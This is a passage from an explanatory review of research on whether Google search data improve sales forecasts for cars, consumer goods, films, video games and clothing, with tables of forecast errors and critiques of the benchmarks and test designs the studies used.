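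log sales(t) = −0.46 + 0.62 × log sales(t−1) + 0.43 × log sales(t−12) + 1.06 × SUV searches(t) − 0.53 × insurance searches(t)

The minus sign means that sales were lower when people searched more for car insurance, holding past sales and SUV searches constant. Varian and Choi do not explain this. Perhaps owners look for cheaper insurance when money is short and they are putting off a new car. Adding searches to the model raised the adjusted R², the share of variance explained after a deduction for the number of coefficients, from 0.71 to 0.81.

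They then ran a rolling-origin test starting in June 2005. Adding the search data cut the mean absolute error of log sales, which is roughly a percentage error, from 6.34% to 5.66%. In the recession from December 2007 to June 2009, the error fell from 8.86% to 6.96%, an improvement of more than a fifth. The test slightly favours the search model because Varian and Choi chose the two search categories through "a little experimentation" with the fit over all the years, including the test months.

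Schaer and colleagues repeated the test and added three standard forecasts based on past sales. One of them, Holt-Winters, is the version of exponential smoothing that allows for trend and season. The table shows the mean percentage errors.

| Forecast | June 2005 to July 2011 | Recession only |
|---|---|---|
| Varian and Choi's benchmark | 6.34% | 8.87% |
| The same with searches | 5.67% | 6.97% |
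| Naive | 6.88% | 5.87% |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 6.70% | 5.75% |
| Holt-Winters | 4.37% | 4.84% |

Holt-Winters had an error 23% lower than the search model's over the whole period and 31% lower in the recession, even though it used less information. The search model used searches from the month it was forecasting, while Holt-Winters used only sales up to the month before.

The recession column is particularly unfavourable to the search model, because even the naive forecast beat it. The original benchmark probably did badly in those months because it gives weight to sales a year earlier, when the market was much bigger. Adding searches corrected part of that error, but so did repeating last month's figure. The 21.5% gain that Varian and Choi report for the recession therefore reflects the weakness of their benchmark more than the predictive value of searches.

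None of the differences between the five methods was statistically significant in the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, so these data do not establish that Holt-Winters is generally better than the search model, or that adding searches improved the original benchmark. The tests could have missed real differences, though, because they are not very sensitive here. If Schaer and colleagues ranked the five methods month by month, two average ranks would have to differ by about 0.7 over the 74 months, and by about 1.4 over the 19 months of recession, to be significantly different. The best estimate is still that Holt-Winters was more accurate, and a forecaster who had to pick one method would have little reason to pick the search model. Searches might improve Holt-Winters too, but the re-run did not test this.

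Coupé (2018), in *Replicating “Predicting the present with Google trends”*, retested the same equation. Varian and Choi's own data and code gave exactly the published coefficients, and newly downloaded data gave similar ones. Searches contributed less when Coupé extended the data to July 2017. Adding them raised the adjusted R² from 0.714 to 0.783 in the new data up to 2011, but only from 0.847 to 0.864 in the longer series. For car sales in New Zealand up to 2011, neither search category had a significant coefficient, and in the longer New Zealand series searches raised the adjusted R² by just 0.005.

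All of Coupé's comparisons measure fit to the data used for estimation, so they may well overstate what searches would add to a real forecast. Coupé guesses that the original result holds only in some places and periods. One possible reason for the weak result in New Zealand is that fewer people search there, which makes the index noisier.

### Knowing the present sooner and seeing further ahead

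Varian and Choi's model is a nowcast that estimates June's sales from June's searches. They say they do not claim to predict the future, and they leave open whether June's searches also help to predict July's sales.

Estimating current sales better is different from forecasting future sales better, and a factory needs the second. For a planner forecasting September's sales in early July, a better estimate of June helps a little because it gives the forecast a better starting point. In Varian and Choi's benchmark, last month's sales have a coefficient of 0.64, so correcting the June figure by 1% changes the September forecast by about 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.26%. This benefit disappears two weeks later, when the official June figure arrives. After that, searches help the planner only if they contain information about September that June's sales do not.

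A carmaker has less use for a nowcast than a government does, because it can count its own orders without waiting for published figures. It might still want an early estimate of the whole market or of its rivals' sales. Central banks have a clearer use for early figures, and Coupé cites a 2014 newspaper report that the Bank of England and the Bank of Israel included Google data in some of their forecasts.

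Most research on national spending tries to estimate current spending sooner. Vosen and Schmidt (2011), in *Forecasting private consumption*, built an indicator of US consumer spending from Google's consumption-related search categories. Because these categories often rise and fall together, they condensed the data into a few common factors. They compared the indicator with the two most common survey measures, the University of Michigan's Consumer Sentiment Index and the Conference Board's Consumer Confidence Index. The search indicator was more accurate in almost all of their experiments, both on the data used for estimation and on later data.

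In *A monthly consumption indicator for Germany based on Internet search query data*, Vosen and Schmidt (2012) tested nowcasts of consumption in real time. They compared a search indicator with two survey benchmarks, which the working-paper version names as the European Commission's consumer confidence and retail trade confidence indicators. The search indicator beat both. Unlike the surveys, it also added information beyond that in other macroeconomic variables.

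The German result is stronger than the American one because it addresses whether searches add predictive value beyond other data. Beating a survey shows that searches are a better measure of consumer mood than asking people, or at least a more useful one. But the survey may add very little to a good forecast from past spending. In their 2016 slides, Schaer and colleagues list the American study among those without an adequate benchmark, such as the naive forecast.

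The results for national car markets are more mixed. Carrière-Swallow and Labbé (2013) found that an index of searches related to car purchases improved nowcasts of car sales in Chile, even though relatively few Chileans used the internet. The size of the improvement is hard to judge because, as Schaer and colleagues point out, the paper reports few of its forecast results. The index was also unstable. When Carrière-Swallow and Labbé downloaded the same series repeatedly over 50 days, the values had a standard deviation of more than 15%. A forecaster who downloads such a series once cannot easily tell a real rise in interest from a change in the sample of searches, so the usual remedy is to average several downloads.

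Barreira, Godinho and Melo, in *Nowcasting unemployment rate and new car sales in south-western Europe*, added search data to simple autoregressive models for France, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Searches improved the nowcasts of unemployment in every country except Spain, but there was little support for using them to nowcast car sales. The difference is plausible, since someone who has just lost a job needs to find out about benefits immediately, while someone who looks at cars may buy one months later or never. Barreira and colleagues suspect that Google's changing samples also explain some of the inconsistencies.

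At the European Central Bank, Nymand-Andersen (2018) examined nowcasts of car sales in the whole euro area, again with a benchmark based on sales one month and twelve months earlier. Nymand-Andersen concluded that Google data may help to nowcast car sales, but that their quality would have to improve before statisticians could use them for more than experimental statistics. Even this could be slightly optimistic, because the same benchmark was less accurate than Holt-Winters in the American data.

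Economists who nowcast gross domestic product (GDP) have gone further in comparing searches with the other figures available at the time. Ferrara and Simoni (2022) found that Google data improved nowcasts even after allowing for official variables, but the size of the gain differed between recessions and stable periods. For the euro area, searches were useful only until the official data became available, as one would expect if most of their value comes from early publication. *Forecasting the present*, an article on this research from the French business school SKEMA, says it is still unclear what Google data add once economists compare them properly with other sources.

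Some evidence suggests that searches help most when the economy changes direction. Besides car sales, Varian and Choi forecast new claims for US unemployment benefits. Adding searches raised the forecast error from 3.37% to 3.68% over the whole period, but lowered it from 3.98% to 3.44% during the recession. This result is more convincing than the one for cars because the benchmark was almost a naive forecast, with a coefficient of 0.98 on the previous week's claims. But a forecaster would have to know that a recession had begun before switching to the search model, and switching to it or back too late would make the forecasts less accurate.

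### Ten car brands in Germany, up to two years ahead

Carmakers need forecasts that reach much further ahead than a nowcast. *Forecasting German Car Sales Using Google Data and Multivariate Models* (Fantazzini and Toktamysova, 2015) uses search data to forecast monthly German car registrations one to 24 months ahead for Volkswagen, Opel, BMW, Toyota, Fiat, Citroën, Jaguar, Kia, Mitsubishi and Suzuki. The registration data run from January 2001 to June 2014, and the search data start in 2004.

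They compared 14 models that used search data with 20 that did not. Many of the models also included economic variables such as unemployment, the petrol price and consumer confidence. The simplest search models used only a brand's registrations and its search index, both from one month and twelve months earlier. The benchmarks included a random walk (the naive forecast with an allowance for trend) and an autoregressive model with twelve monthly lags.

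Search data made little difference at short horizons. Most models had similar errors up to eight or ten months ahead, and the random walk was hard to beat in the first few months. Fantazzini and Toktamysova conclude that the most accurate models tended to be those without search data at short and medium horizons, and those with it beyond twelve months. The two-variable models did especially well at long horizons.

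The table shows how regular this pattern is in their detailed results. It gives the number of brands, out of ten, for which the best linear model with search data had a smaller squared error than the best one without it.

| Horizon | Seasonally adjusted registrations | Unadjusted registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 6 |
| 12 months | 3 | 6 |
| 18 months | 8 | 6 |
| 24 months | 7 | 7 |

The search models improve after twelve months in the adjusted data, but in the unadjusted data, which production planners work with, they win about as often at six months as at 24. Seven wins out of ten is also not strong evidence, because if each brand's result were a coin toss, seven or more wins would occur 17% of the time. A lopsided result is even more likely when brands' sales rise and fall together.

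The gain from adding searches also varies widely between brands. In seasonally adjusted data, Toyota's typical forecast error 24 months ahead (the root mean squared error) was about 2,000 cars a month with searches and 2,800 without. Volkswagen's was about 4,200 either way. For Fiat, the best linear model with searches had an error of about 4,100 cars, compared with 1,200 for the best one without them. In Fiat's unadjusted data, the error was lower with searches (1,350) than without (2,280). Seasonal adjustment may not explain the whole reversal, because the two tests also cover slightly different years.

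These comparisons are between the best models in each group, chosen using the test results themselves. A planner in 2008 could not have known which of the 34 models would be best, and the best one often changed with the horizon. Fantazzini and Toktamysova partly address this problem with a model confidence set, a procedure that starts with all the models and drops the significantly less accurate ones until the rest no longer differ significantly in accuracy. For half of the brands, most or all of the models remained in the set at horizons up to 10 or 12 months. At longer horizons only a few remained, and many of these were two-variable search models.

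This is real evidence in favour of search data, but it is probably weaker than it looks. The test period for adjusted data has 69 months, enough for 46 forecasts made 24 months ahead. Each forecast shares 23 of its 24 months with the next, so together they contain far less information than 46 independent forecasts. The procedure allows for correlation between errors by resampling them in 12-month blocks, but these are only half as long as the forecast horizon.

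It is also unclear why searches should help two years ahead when they barely help next month, since few people research a car for two years before buying it. A brand's search index might measure slow changes in its popularity that take years to affect registrations fully. Fantazzini and Toktamysova emphasise that small models forecast better at long range because they need few coefficients, and that search data summarise a lot of information in one variable.

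The search models may do better partly because they are small, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of searches. The successful ones use registrations from one and twelve months earlier, but none of the 34 models is the same model without searches. Among the models without searches, the random walk uses only the latest figure, the autoregressive benchmark uses all twelve lags, and the others add economic variables. Some of the gain could therefore come from dropping ten lags. A further test supports this, in which Fantazzini and Toktamysova added nonlinear autoregressive models, often with only a few lags. In forecasts 24 months ahead, these beat the best linear search model for six brands in adjusted data and five in unadjusted data. Search models came first overall for only three and four brands, respectively.

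Fantazzini and Toktamysova also left out exponential smoothing, which they mention as a subject for future research. Their results therefore don't show whether Holt-Winters would have beaten their search models as it beat Varian and Choi's.

The 24-month forecasts probably did not use searches that had not yet happened, although Schaer and colleagues assumed in their 2016 slides that they did. Fantazzini and Toktamysova write in the article that they chose multivariate models to produce "multi-step ahead forecasts for all variables, Google data included". Some of the larger models also contain variables they do not forecast, mainly the Euribor interest rate, and the future values of these variables must come from elsewhere. This does not affect the small models that did best at long range, because they contain only registrations and searches.

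Fantazzini and Toktamysova also checked whether their results depended on the day they downloaded the search data. When they replaced the index from 15 August 2014 with an average of downloads up to 2 September, almost all the forecasting models had nearly the same errors, except some very large ones for Toyota and Kia that were difficult to estimate anyway. For well-known brands in a large country, the sampling noise that troubled the researchers in Chile seems to be a minor problem. Results for twelve more brands, including Porsche and Ford, were similar to the original ten.

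### Brand names, model names and unwanted searches

Fantazzini and Toktamysova used Google's category for each brand, which includes searches by owners and fans as well as buyers. When an algorithm chooses among categories, it can pick ones that are harder to interpret. When Varian and Choi forecast consumer confidence in Australia, their selection method picked two categories of vehicle searches, which they could connect with the petrol price, and "Crime & Justice", which they could not explain. Together the three categories lowered the forecast error by 9%, but a forecaster has little reason to expect an unexplained link to last.

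Researchers at the University of Hohenheim instead tried to separate likely buyers from other people by choosing individual keywords. They forecast Honda's monthly car sales in the US, using data from January 2004 to February 2019. They used Google's keyword planner for advertisers to find words that people combine with car names. They tested the brand name, the names of four models that make up about 90% of Honda's sales (Civic, Accord, CR-V and Odyssey), and both together. They could add words that suggest a purchase, such as "new", "buy" and "dealers", to each set, or exclude searches containing words such as "repair", "used" and "parts".

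The equations were estimated on data up to August 2017 and tested on the next 18 months. Searches for the brand name alone predicted sales with a mean absolute error of 16,797 cars a month. Using searches for the four model names instead reduced the error to 7,564, and excluding searches that contained unwanted words reduced it by another 5%, to 7,184. Adding purchase words did not improve the predictions.

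Choosing between the brand name and the model names mattered far more than excluding owners. One reason may be that someone who types "Honda" could be interested in a motorcycle or company news, while someone who types "Civic" is at least thinking about a particular car. Counting only searches that include purchase words leaves out people who plan to buy a Civic but type just "Civic".

The best search equation had an error up to 27% lower than a benchmark using sales one month and twelve months earlier, which is impressive for an equation with searches as its only variable. The test covered 18 months, but each forecast used actual searches from the same month or the month before, so the result doesn't show how well searches forecast sales 18 months ahead. The researchers also tried many combinations of searches and economic variables and chose the one with the lowest error in the test. Because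 the test was only 18 months long, some of that equation's lead over the others could be luck. Again, the benchmarks did not include exponential smoothing.

Over the years used for estimation, every search series correlated most strongly with sales in the same month. In the test months, searches from one month earlier did slightly better. A lead of a month or less is much too short for a factory that plans half a year ahead.

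### Televisions, smartphones and calendars

Cars are expensive and people take a long time to choose them, but with most other goods there is less time between search and purchase. Schultz (2020), in *Forecasting Sales of Durable Goods*, measured this delay for seven product groups in Germany. The sales data come from a panel of 15,515 households that recorded their purchases in 2014 and 2015. For each group, Schultz used a single search term, such as the German word for television.

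The forecasting equation contains the previous week's sales, the average price, an indicator for December and the search index. Schultz first looked for the delay at which searches explained sales best. For four groups the best delay was zero, so Schultz used one week instead to keep the forecast practical. The table shows the root mean squared error in weekly purchases by the panel.

| Product group | Delay with the best fit | Error without searches | Error with searches | Reduction |
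|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio books | None | 8.24 | 8.12 | 1.5% |
| Smartphones | None | 12.04 | 11.86 | 1.5% |
| Hi-fi systems | None | 8.12 | 7.56 | 6.9% |
| Calendars | None | 45.18 | 38.68 | 14.4% |
| Blu-ray players | 1 week | 5.24 | 5.01 | 4.4% |
| Children's books | 1 week | 46.76 | 39.83 | 14.8% |
| Televisions | 3 weeks | 8.76 | 8.37 | 4.5% |

The average reduction in error is 6.8%. (Schultz gives 7.68%, dividing each difference by the smaller error.) Televisions have the longest delay, as expected for the most expensive product listed. But error falls most for calendars and children's books, which cost about eight or nine euros and need little research.

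The likely reason is seasonality. People search for and buy calendars at the end of the year, and the equation captures this only through its December indicator. When Schultz added searches, the December effect for hi-fi systems fell from 14.3 to 3.3 extra purchases a week, and for audio books and Blu-ray players it roughly halved. The search index therefore accounted for some of the variation that a proper seasonal pattern would have explained. Two years of data are hardly enough to estimate such a pattern. Searches may therefore be a reasonable substitute when a retailer has a short sales history, but they probably help less when it has ten years of records.

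The errors in the table also come from the same 105 weeks that Schultz used to estimate the equations. Schultz reports similar results with the last 17 weeks held out but doesn't give the figures. The improvement for audio books and smartphones was too small to justify the extra coefficient, according to an information criterion. Schultz also used a statistics program to select a model for each group. The selected models included searches for hi-fi systems and children's books, but not for audio books, Blu-ray players, smartphones or televisions.

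Leaving out searches matters most for televisions, because three weeks' warning would give a shop time to order more stock. Smartphone searches and purchases rise in the same week, so by the time a retailer sees the search index, the customers have already bought their phones.

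## Do searches predict the sales of a single product?

A single product's sales are harder to forecast than a market's or a brand's because both the sales and the search index are noisier. How much searches can improve the forecast depends largely on whether the product is already on sale. Before launch, there are no past sales, so a search-based forecast has to be compared with one based on the product's features or on similar products. After launch, it has to be compared with one based on last week's sales.

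### Films, games and songs before release

Without a sales history, a forecaster can look for patterns across products instead of across months. Suppose a games publisher studies its earlier releases and finds this relationship:

first-month sales = 20,000 + 3,000 × (search index in the week before release)

The search forecast for a new game with an index of 60 is 200,000 copies. A simple benchmark is the average sales of the publisher's earlier games, which is 150,000 copies. If the new game sells 180,000 copies, the search forecast is off by 20,000 and the benchmark by 30,000.

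This only works if an index of 60 means the same number of searches for every game, which separate downloads from Google Trends do not guarantee. *Consumer Online Search and New-Product Marketing* (Kim, 2013), a dissertation on US films, avoids this problem by comparing keywords in pairs. If film A gets twice as many searches as film B in one download, and B gets five times as many as film C in another, then A gets ten times as many as C.

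Goel and four colleagues at Yahoo made forecasts for individual films, games and songs, typically days to weeks ahead. Adding search data generally gave only a modest improvement over models built on other public data. This finding is more credible because Yahoo ran a search engine. A modest gain may also be worth more here than in a monthly forecast for a brand, because a studio gets only one opening weekend for a film and cannot correct its plans a month later.

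Google (2013) studied 99 of the top films of 2012 and claimed that searches related to a film's trailer four weeks before release, combined with the season and whether the film belonged to a franchise, predicted opening-weekend revenue with 94% accuracy. *Dissecting Google's Box Office Prediction Study* (2013), a critique on the cinema industry website Celluloid Junkie, also describes a model for the day before release. That model used searches and ad clicks from the final week, the number of cinemas and franchise status, and was 92% accurate. Searches alone explained 70% of the variation in revenue.

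Google's announcement does not define accuracy. If it means the share of variation explained, a figure of 94% still allows large errors. For example, if opening revenues have a standard deviation of $40 million across films, the typical error is √0.06 × 40, or about $10 million. The announcement also gives no accuracy figure for a model that uses only season and franchise status, so readers can't tell how much the trailer searches added. The forecast also gets slightly worse as the release approaches, which is odd because a forecaster on the day before release could still use the trailer searches from a month earlier.

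Another problem is that the sample included only the year's biggest hits, so it left out any film that many people searched for but few went to see. Leaving out such films makes searches look more reliable than they would be for a studio, which doesn't know in advance which of its films will be hits.

Google also estimated that a film with 250,000 more searches than a similar film in the week before release was likely to earn up to $4.3 million more on its opening weekend, and one with 20,000 more paid clicks up to $7.5 million more. That comes to about $17 per search and $375 per click. At roughly $8 a ticket, $375 is about 47 tickets, so the clicks themselves can't be producing most of this revenue. They probably reflect a film's general popularity and the size of its advertising campaign.

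Search Engine Land's *Google Claims Searches & Paid Clicks Can Predict Box Office Success* reports a similar result for films already in cinemas, where 10,000 more paid clicks from Monday to Thursday were associated with $1.9 million to $3.5 million more in revenue. Celluloid Junkie points out that Google earns most of its money from paid clicks and that Google's paper encourages studios to keep buying them. It also notes that most film marketing starts about four weeks before release. A studio already knows its advertising budget, so a fair benchmark would include it.

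### When many searches do not mean many sales

Searches can track sales well on average but fail to predict the sales of a particular product. Kim's explanation is that some people look up a new film because they expect it to be good, while others do so because they are unsure about its quality. In Kim's data on US films, both expected quality and uncertainty were associated with more searches before release, but only expected quality increased the rate at which searches turned into opening-week revenue.

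Suppose two films each get 100,000 searches in the week before release. Most people looking up the first liked the trailer, while most people looking up the second have read conflicting reports about it. A model that treats the searches alike will forecast the same revenue for both, probably too low for the first and too high for the second. Adding a measure of expected quality could reduce this error.

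Kim also found, in a sample of 153 films, that the number of blog posts before release did not explain opening-week revenue once the model included searches. Searches therefore seem to contain most of the information in blog posts that helps predict opening revenue. Searches also respond to advertising, and marketing researchers sometimes use them as the outcome to be explained, as Du and Hsieh (2023) describe in their review of the field, *Leveraging Online Search Data as a Source of Marketing Insights*.

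A newer idea is to track AI agents instead of people. According to EIDR's *Can AI Traffic Predict Box Office Results?*, Bruce Nash, who founded the film database The-Numbers.com, argues that cinemas can use the agents' activity to decide six months ahead which films to put on more screens. That would be a much longer lead than in Google's study. To support this claim, Nash would need forecasts saved before release and a benchmark that includes information already public at that point, such as the cast and whether the film is a sequel.

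### Games: from launch to the whole life cycle

A manufacturer also needs to know how many units it will sell after the opening weeks. Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes (2019) studied video game series in *Estimating the market potential with pre-release buzz*. A forecaster can assume, as a benchmark, that a new game will sell like earlier ones in its series. Searches before release can then indicate whether people are more or less interested this time.

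Schaer and colleagues found useful information in searches up to 17 weeks before a game's release, which is early enough to change a production run or an advertising plan. Using it improved forecasts of the game's lifetime sales by up to 20%, though the typical gain must be smaller. The explanatory power of searches also differed from one generation of a game to the next, so a publisher could not be sure that a relationship estimated on the second game in a series would hold for the fourth.

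In *Predictive competitive intelligence with prerelease online search traffic* (2022), Schaer, Kourentzes and Fildes use searches made before a game's release to predict a competitor's sales. A publisher has detailed sales figures for its own games but not for a rival's next one, though it can see how many people are searching for that game. Their model learns from the publisher's own past sales, then uses searches for the rival's game to predict how well it will sell. Its predictions were more than 18% more accurate than those of models that used only internal sales data and product characteristics.

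This is some of the best evidence that searches predict the sales of a single product. The benchmark uses the information a publisher would have, and the searches come from before the release. The result is also more convincing because it comes from the same three researchers who were so critical of other studies with search data. Still, video games suit this method unusually well, since publishers announce them months ahead and many have distinctive names, neither of which is true of a new kind of kitchen knife.

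### New clothes, and searches from the previous year

Sales of a new garment are harder to predict from searches because hardly anyone searches for a particular dress before it reaches the shops. In *Well Googled is Half Done* (2022), Skenderi, Joppi and colleagues therefore used searches for each product's category, colour and fabric. Their data cover 5,577 products that the Italian fast-fashion company Nunalie sold in 100 shops between 2016 and 2019. They collected the search indices for the 52 weeks before each product's release, downloading each index ten times and averaging the results to reduce sampling noise.

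They first compared each product's 12 weeks of sales with every 12-week stretch of the search data. The strongest correlations mostly came from searches made 42 to 30 weeks (roughly ten to seven months) before release. That period loosely matches the end of the same fashion season the year before.

These correlations are weak evidence that searches in one year predict demand in the next. A year of data contains 41 overlapping 12-week stretches, so three search terms give 123 comparisons for each product, and some will match well by chance. Sales of a new item typically peak after about a week, and searches for seasonal clothes probably fall as their season ends, so the two curves could also have a similar shape without searches predicting the level of sales. Skenderi and colleagues excluded the 34% of sales series that failed a test for stable behaviour over time, but such a test can't detect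 much in 12 observations.

Their forecasting test is more informative. They trained several models on 5,080 products and forecast the first six weeks of sales for the 497 newest ones. Their own model is a transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input. It uses a photograph of the product, a short description, the release date and the search data. The other models are gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and two recurrent networks, which forecast one week at a time.

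The error measure is the sum of the absolute errors divided by total sales. If a dress sells 50, 40 and 30 units in three weeks and the forecasts were 40, 45 and 45, the errors add up to 30 out of 120 units, or 25%. The table compares each model with and without searches. The version with 28 weeks of search data simulates a forecast made when the company orders its first stock, usually two months before the season, and the version with 52 weeks simulates one made just before release.

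| Model | No searches | 52 weeks of searches | 28 weeks of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 64.1% | 63.5% | 64.3% |
| Recurrent network, simple version | 63.3% | 65.9% | 64.1% |
| Recurrent network with attention | 59.5% | 59.0% | 58.7% |
| Transformer | 56.7% | 55.2% | 56.8% |

With all 52 weeks, searches helped three of the four models and lowered the transformer's error by 1.5 percentage points, a relative drop of just under 3%. With 28 weeks, they helped only one model and did not improve the transformer. This weakens the practical case considerably, because the company most needs an early signal for its first order. Most of the clothes are already made by the time of release.

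Another version of the transformer also used details of the product's shape, such as a V-neck, and searches for those details. It had lower errors, of 54.2% and 54.4%. But Skenderi and colleagues don't report a version with the shape details and without the searches, so the improvement could come from either.

Simple benchmarks did quite well in this test. One averaged the sales of the 11 earlier products most similar in category, colour and fabric. Its error was 59.8%, lower than that of gradient boosting or the simple recurrent network, even when those models used search data. Adding search data to a complicated model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will beat a method a shop could run on a spreadsheet.

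When the transformer used searches alone, with no photograph or description, its error was 58.2%. This result may overstate how much information searches contain about demand, because a year of searches for "red", "cotton" and "dress" up to a certain date also indicates roughly what the product is and when it goes on sale. The network could use the series to recognise the type of product and then predict what such products usually sell. A fairer measure of the searches' value is how much they improve the forecast when the network already has the other information.

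The transformer gave the most weight to old searches. For 231 of the 497 test products, the greatest weight fell 42 to 30 weeks before release, and for another 145 it fell even earlier. This agrees with the correlations, but the weights show only which searches the model emphasized, and the gain was still just 3%.

### 78 video games after launch

In 2018, Schaer and colleagues tested whether searches for a video game's title improved forecasts of its weekly sales after launch. They used worldwide sales of 78 games on physical discs and cartridges, including Call of Duty and FIFA titles. Half of the sales series were longer than 160 weeks. They ended each series when the game reached 95% of its recorded sales, because the last few copies sell too irregularly to model.

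The researchers used a rolling window and no future search data, and allowed up to six weekly lags each of sales and searches. The table gives the average error relative to that of the naive forecast, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the naive forecast's.

| Model | 20-week window, 1 week ahead | 20-week window, 6 weeks ahead | 52-week window, 1 week ahead | 52-week window, 6 weeks ahead |
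|---|---|---|---|---|
| With searches (ARX) | 1.188 | 1.252 | 1.005 | 0.985 |
| Without searches (AR) | 1.147 | 1.339 | 1.001 | 0.999 |
| ARIMA | 1.069 | 1.098 | 1.094 | 1.097 |
| Exponential smoothing | 1.066 | 1.090 | 1.038 | 1.040 |
| Naive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With a 20-week window, the search model's error one week ahead was 18.8% higher than the naive forecast's, and the naive forecast was significantly better than every other method. With a 52-week window, the search model and the naive forecast were about equally accurate. Six weeks ahead, the search model was 1.5% better, but the difference was not significant.

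Comparing the first two rows shows what searches added to the AR model. Searches made its forecasts slightly worse one week ahead. Six weeks ahead, they reduced its error by 6.5% with the short window and by 1.4% with the long one. The average reduction over all the tests was 2.8%, which was again not significant. A study that used only the AR model as its benchmark could have reported an improvement from search data, even though a company would usually have forecast at least as well by repeating last week's figure.

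The longer window helps because 20 weeks are very few for estimating up to 12 lag coefficients. But a 52-week window also means that the first forecast comes after the first year, when sales are calmer, so more data may not be the only reason for the improvement. These effects can be roughly separated using the results by age of the game, which come from forecasts three weeks ahead with a 20-week window.

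| Weeks since launch | With searches | Without searches | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 35 | 1.665 | 1.560 | 1.046 |
| 36 to 43 | 1.308 | 1.292 | 1.119 |
| 44 to 51 | 1.200 | 1.184 | 1.046 |
| 52 to end of life | 1.110 | 1.161 | 1.071 |

At this horizon, the search model's relative error was 1.184 over all weeks and 1.110 from week 52 onwards. With the longer window, it fell to 1.007. So less than half of the improvement seems to come from leaving out the first year, and the rest from estimating the model on more data.

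In the table, searches made the AR model worse throughout the part of the first year that Schaer and colleagues could test, and improved it only afterwards. They had expected the opposite, because they thought searches might be most useful early on, when people look up a game before buying it, and less useful later, when more of the searches could come from owners who need support. Overfitting may explain the early results, because early sales have many spikes, which make it more likely.

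However, the test begins 28 weeks after launch, because estimating the model requires data from the earlier weeks. By then a game may have made a large part of its sales. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well searches predict sales in the first few months, when a publisher most needs to know whether to produce more copies.

Schaer and colleagues also tried nowcasts with searches from the same week. This reduced the search model's relative error slightly, from 1.188 to 1.145 with a 20-week window and from 1.005 to 1.004 with a 52-week window. Neither nowcast beat the naive forecast, which uses last week's sales.

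The researchers do not claim that these results hold for other products. They used only linear models, and they note that sales series with sudden spikes are very hard to predict without information about what causes the spikes. Their test also favored searches, because they chose the games' titles as keywords years later, when it was clear that the titles worked well. A company with a new product has to choose its keywords before it knows how people will search for it.

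### Searches and purchases in the same week

Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi, in *Evaluating the Use of Internet Search Volumes for Time Series Modeling*, examined the timing of searches and sales more directly for 96 games. They estimated a vector autoregression of sales and searches for each game, with up to five weekly lags. Past searches helped explain current sales for 21% of the games, and past sales helped explain current searches for 14%. For 46%, unexpected changes in sales and searches occurred in the same week.

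Searches helped to explain later sales for 20 of the 96 games. Chance alone should produce about five significant results at the 5% level, so the relationship is probably real for some of the 20. But Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi found no characteristic that would identify these games in advance. The link between searches and sales in the same week was significant for Far Cry 4 and Battlefield 4 but not for Far Cry 3 or Battlefield 3, so a publisher can't assume that a relationship found for the last game in a series will apply to the next.

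They then forecast the last four weeks of each series with and without past searches. For about 59% of the games, the error was smaller without searches. If searches made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so this isn't strong evidence that including searches makes forecasts worse. For Michael Jackson: The Experience, a brief change in searches caused a large error in the sales forecast, while actual sales continued on their stable path.

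This test predicts the last weeks of each series, which often come late in a game's life, when little depends on the forecast. Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi say that predicting those weeks may not be realistic in practice. They also had to estimate some missing sales figures. The study does not independently confirm the 78-game experiment, since both use Google's index and sales estimates from the same company, VGChartz. If those estimates misplace sales by a week or two, both studies could miss a short lead.

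Ambiguous names were also a problem. Ruohonen and Hyrynsalmi excluded games such as Cars, Skate and Robots because most people who type these words are looking for something else. Other games are missing because too few people searched for them. Search data should therefore work relatively well for the games that remain.

Searches also did not improve forecasts of hardware sales in another test that Schaer and colleagues describe. Jun and colleagues (2017) added searches to forecasts of worldwide netbook sales and of Nintendo Wii console sales, and neither forecast beat the benchmark.

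### Speciality food and cookware

Some researchers do report more accurate forecasts for products already on sale. Boone, Ganeshan and colleagues (2018) worked with an online retailer of fine food and cookware and found that search data reduced its forecast errors (*Can Google Trends Improve Your Sales Forecast?*). They estimated their models on sales from 2012 to 2015 and tested them on sales from 2016, as one of them describes in *What Can Google Trends Tell Managers About Predicting Sales?*.

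| Product | Search terms | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Appetiser | "Antipasto", "Hors d'oeuvres" | 3.65% |
| Speciality meat | "Summer sausage" | 3.76% |
| Wine and cheese gift | "Gifts for colleagues" | 5.33% |
| Cookware | "William Sonoma coupon" | 7.66% |

None of the search terms is the product's name. Like the fashion researchers, Boone and colleagues solved the problem of sparse data by counting broader searches. The cookware term names another retailer. Someone looking for a coupon has probably already decided to buy and may only be choosing a shop.

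The benchmark is a version of the model without searches, so the comparison measures what searches add. It does not show that the search model would beat exponential smoothing. Sales of the appetiser and searches for antipasto both peak around Thanksgiving, and a benchmark with a good seasonal pattern would already predict the sales peak. Searches could still help by showing that people are starting their holiday shopping earlier than usual.

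Ganeshan says that choosing the search terms took some trial and error and conversations with product managers. The managers' knowledge makes an accidental match less likely. But if the researchers also looked at 2016 sales while choosing the terms, their test was not fully independent. Four products from one shop are also too few to show what a typical retailer would gain.

The short horizon further limits the practical value. Schaer and colleagues list this study among those that forecast only one period ahead, and they question how useful such forecasts are for managing stock. A forecast for next week could help a shop decide how many packers it needs, or how much to reorder from a nearby warehouse, but it comes too late for ordering cookware from a factory overseas. At this horizon, a gain of 4% to 8% is plausible and would be worth having because the data cost nothing, though it is far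 smaller than the gains of 18% or more that researchers have reported for games before release.

Ganeshan gives an example of a surge in searches that would cause such a model to mispredict sales. When President Trump criticised the department store Nordstrom in 2017, searches for it rose sharply. Some people wanted to boycott the store and others to support it, and its co-president called the effect on sales negligible.

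### What car buyers care about

Searches for a car's name can indicate that the car is becoming more popular, but not why. In *Leveraging Trends in Online Searches for Product Features in Market Response Modeling*, Du, Hu and Damangir (2014) looked instead at searches for five features: fuel economy, acceleration, purchase cost, running cost and body type. They combined these searches with sales and marketing data for 80 vehicles sold in the US between January 2004 and April 2011.

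Their model treats a car as a bundle of features. In simplified form, the contribution of one feature to a car's attractiveness is:

contribution = (a + b × searches for the feature) × the car's level of the feature

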